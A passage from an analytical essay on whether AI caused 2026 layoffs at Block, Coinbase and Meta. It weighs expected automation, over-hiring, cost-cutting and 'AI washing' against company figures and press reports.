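| AI already does the work | No | Output holds up with fewer people |
| Managers expect AI to do the work soon | No, or not yet | The firm rehires if the tools disappoint |
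| The firm wants the money for AI | No | AI spending rises, and colleagues take over the work or nobody does it |
| AI is an excuse | Yes | Output holds up if the staff really were surplus |

AI is a cause of the layoffs in the first three situations, but only those in the first show that AI can do the work.

Salesforce's cuts in customer support are a claimed example of the first. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he "needs less heads" after cutting 4,000 support jobs as AI took over some of the work (Fortune, 2026). Procter & Gamble's plan fits the second better, since it runs to 2030. SAP's decision to stop almost all hiring to pay for its use of AI shows how the third can reduce jobs, although a hiring stop isn't a layoff. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the count, thinks this is widespread. He said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it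 is taking "the money for those roles".

The first and last situations are hard to tell apart from outside because the firm gets by with fewer people in both. This is the main difficulty in judging Block's case.

### Block

On 26 February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, wrote in the *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better". He also expected most companies to make similar changes within a year.

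Block wasn't in financial trouble. Its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) grew by 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion. But it had hired very fast during the pandemic, growing from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, according to Small (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’* In November 2023 it capped its workforce at 12,000, The Decoder reports. It then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* in The Block, an unrelated news site.

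Block had already begun another round of layoffs before Dorsey mentioned AI. On 7 February, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that managers were warning hundreds of people during performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. A 10% cut would have been about 1,000 people, a quarter of the number Block announced 19 days later. Even if Block would have dismissed all of them without AI, that would not explain the other 3,000 job cuts.

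Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, offered two figures as evidence that AI explained the layoffs. One was a 40% rise in developer productivity since September (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). If every employee had become 40% more productive, Block could have done the same work with 29% fewer people (1/1.4 = 0.71). But Block went from 10,000 people to 6,000, so each remaining person would have to do 67% more to keep output the same. The 40% also applies only to engineers and seems to describe how fast they produce code and features. At other firms, code output has risen much more than finished work.

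Her second figure was gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. But most of that increase comes from the layoffs. With 2025's gross profit and 6,000 employees, the figure would be $1.73 million, whatever the reason for the cut.

The earlier figures in the same series are better evidence for Ahuja. Block made about $500,000 per employee in 2019, before the hiring boom, and twice that by 2025. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, and much of the recent growth came from lending. The division that includes Cash App's loans produced about two-thirds of the increase in gross profit between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. Still, a company whose only problem was leftover pandemic staff would probably make less per employee than it did before the pandemic.

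Critics compare Block with its competitors. For every dollar of gross profit, Block kept 16 cents as operating profit, compared with 41 cents at PayPal and 53 cents at Adyen, according to figures in CTech. Block expects the February layoffs to save $800–900 million a year, about 8% of its 2025 gross profit. That would raise its operating profit per dollar of gross profit to roughly 25 cents, still far below PayPal's. The companies have different businesses, but the comparison makes it plausible that Block could have cut costs this much without any new technology.

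Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired, and blamed his own decision to build separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected this in mid-2024, and that critics ignored how much more complicated its business had become. By December he was emphasising management more. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he attributed the layoffs to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information. AI might help a company manage with fewer layers, but companies were removing managers long before AI existed.

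Events since the layoffs don't settle whether AI caused them. Gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.24 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, and Dorsey said in August that Block was shipping products faster, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Both could have happened whether AI had taken over the work or the dismissed staff had been surplus. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, attribute the quarter's results to Cash App and steady consumer spending.

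Block has not reversed the cut. By mid-March it had rehired about four people, one of whom said managers had blamed the dismissal on a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Ahuja said the company would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering. In November Block made further cuts in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, a retelling of a Business Insider report by the entertainment site Baller Alert, says the internal notice mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but not AI specifically.

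It is unclear how many of the 4,000 were programmers. At least one worked on AI and had joined only weeks earlier (Estrada, 2026). Block's spending on product development, which should include most engineers' pay, was 11% lower in the third quarter than a year before, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Staff fell much more, by 40%, so Block may have kept a larger share of its engineers than of its other employees, or put much of the savings into AI.

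On the evidence, the layoffs are best explained by a mix of expected automation and overdue cost-cutting. Some of the work may already have been automated, but Block's figures don't show that AI could replace 40% of its staff in February.

### Coinbase and Meta

Falling crypto prices could also explain Coinbase's cut of about 700 jobs, because the company earns much of its money from cryptocurrency trading. In June 2022 it laid off about 1,100 people after prices fell, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said it had grown too quickly. AI coding tools can't have been responsible for those layoffs, because Copilot only went on general sale that month. Crypto prices fell again in late 2025, when Block's own bitcoin lost $234 million in value.

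Armstrong's dismissal of engineers who wouldn't use AI tools is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because a firm that dismisses someone for refusing a tool still wants an engineer who will use it. Better evidence would be a larger cut than Coinbase made in earlier downturns of similar severity, concentrated in jobs that agents can do. Without such evidence, falling revenue is at least as plausible an explanation for the 700 job cuts as expected automation.

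Meta's layoffs have stronger links to AI. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) lists Meta among the large technology companies that cut jobs this year. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in the same year that it began recording employees' computer use to train agents. This suggests that managers expected automation but had not achieved it, since Meta wouldn't need to record people doing work that its agents could already do.

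Meta is also one of the companies spending most on AI, so saving money may have been one reason for the layoffs. If each job cost $400,000 a year, cutting 8,000 would save $3.2 billion. Companies worldwide are investing over $1 trillion in AI in 2026. If Meta accounted for a twentieth of that, the savings would cover about 6% of its investment, far too little to pay for its data centres. But layoffs on this scale can reassure investors that the company is controlling its other costs.

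Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for Meta's 2026 layoffs than for its earlier ones. The company announced 11,000 cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023, after Mark Zuckerberg had wrongly expected its pandemic growth to last. Those cuts should have removed much of the surplus, although a company can over-hire more than once. Expected automation is the most plausible of the four meanings for Meta, probably combined with a wish to free money for AI. The total of 8,000 doesn't show how many were engineers.

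The lawsuit over how Meta selected 26 people for dismissal doesn't show whether AI caused the layoffs, because a company can use software to choose whom to lay off without automating any of their jobs.

### AI washing and cuts made in anticipation

Some people suspect companies of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. By citing AI, a chief executive can present a cut as foresight instead of admitting that over-hiring was a mistake. Om Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, accuses Block, Amazon, Google and Meta of using AI as cover for careless expansion during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes both deep cynicism about such announcements and real fear of being replaced by AI.

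Many of these companies did hire too many people, and today's tools don't seem to save enough time to justify cuts of 40%. But AI may still have contributed to the layoffs, because managers can cut jobs based on what they expect AI to do.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people and believes that agents will let it manage with 60 in two years. It could cut ten jobs every few months as the agents improve, but each round would make the remaining staff wonder who was next, and the best of them might leave. If the firm cuts only once, it has to go straight to 60, and until the agents improve, those 60 people will have more work than they can handle with the agents' help.

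Ahuja described almost this choice to Estrada. Block's leaders considered a series of smaller cuts but chose one large one, partly because of morale. She also accepted that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term, as we'd expect if AI couldn't yet do everything the dismissed employees had done. If this account is accurate, AI caused many of the layoffs even though it hadn't replaced the people who lost their jobs.

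Firms can therefore cut jobs because of planned automation before it works, even if it never does. These losses are just as real for the workers, but they are much weaker evidence of what AI can do than losses caused by automation that already works. They should also be easier to reverse, because if the agents perform worse than expected, the firm has to rehire or accept that less work gets done, whereas a firm that has dismissed surplus staff doesn't have to do either.

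A company can use this reply to defend almost any cut, since outsiders can't observe what its managers expected. Plans written before the announcement would be better evidence of those expectations, especially if they listed which tasks AI would take over and when. Block says its leaders set no overall percentage in advance and built the cuts up from individual teams' plans, so it may have such documents. Its new cuts in November are some evidence against the claim of a single decisive reduction, but they don't show that the original expectation was insincere.

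AI washing also can't be universal. If AI were always the most attractive excuse, companies would probably have cited it for more than 1,265 cuts in October. Employers have cited market and economic conditions most often in 2026. Some companies have played down AI's role in their layoffs, and they may be trying to avoid the kind of public backlash Duolingo faced over its AI policy. The counts could therefore be too high for some companies and too low for others.

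The kind of company citing AI for layoffs changed in November. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how their work gets done. Pandemic over-hiring was mainly a problem at technology companies, so the recent layoffs are better described as cuts made in anticipation of AI than as corrections for over-hiring that companies blame on AI.

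### What investors reward and companies disclose

Block's shares rose by nearly 18% the day after its announcement. They had fallen 40% since early 2025, so they were still about 29% below their earlier level. Other chief executives have probably noticed the rise. According to Lichtenberg, of the technology companies in the Russell 3000 (a broad index of US shares) that reported third-quarter results, more than half mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls.

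Block's share price can't show whether investors believed the AI explanation. On the day it announced the layoffs, Block also reported strong results and raised its forecast for 2026 adjusted operating profit to 54% above the previous year's. Investors who thought AI had nothing to do with the layoffs could still have welcomed the lower costs. The savings should cover the $495 million restructuring cost in about seven months. To isolate the effect of the AI explanation, researchers would have to compare many similar layoffs that companies explained in different ways.

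Company filings don't resolve the question either. Block filed Dorsey's letter with the US securities regulator. The letter gives the number of jobs cut and detailed financial information, but its argument that AI justifies the cuts rests largely on Dorsey's beliefs about the future. It doesn't list which tasks AI had taken over or how many of the 4,000 people used to do them. Companies could publish both with each announcement, so that outsiders could check a year later whether AI was still doing the work.
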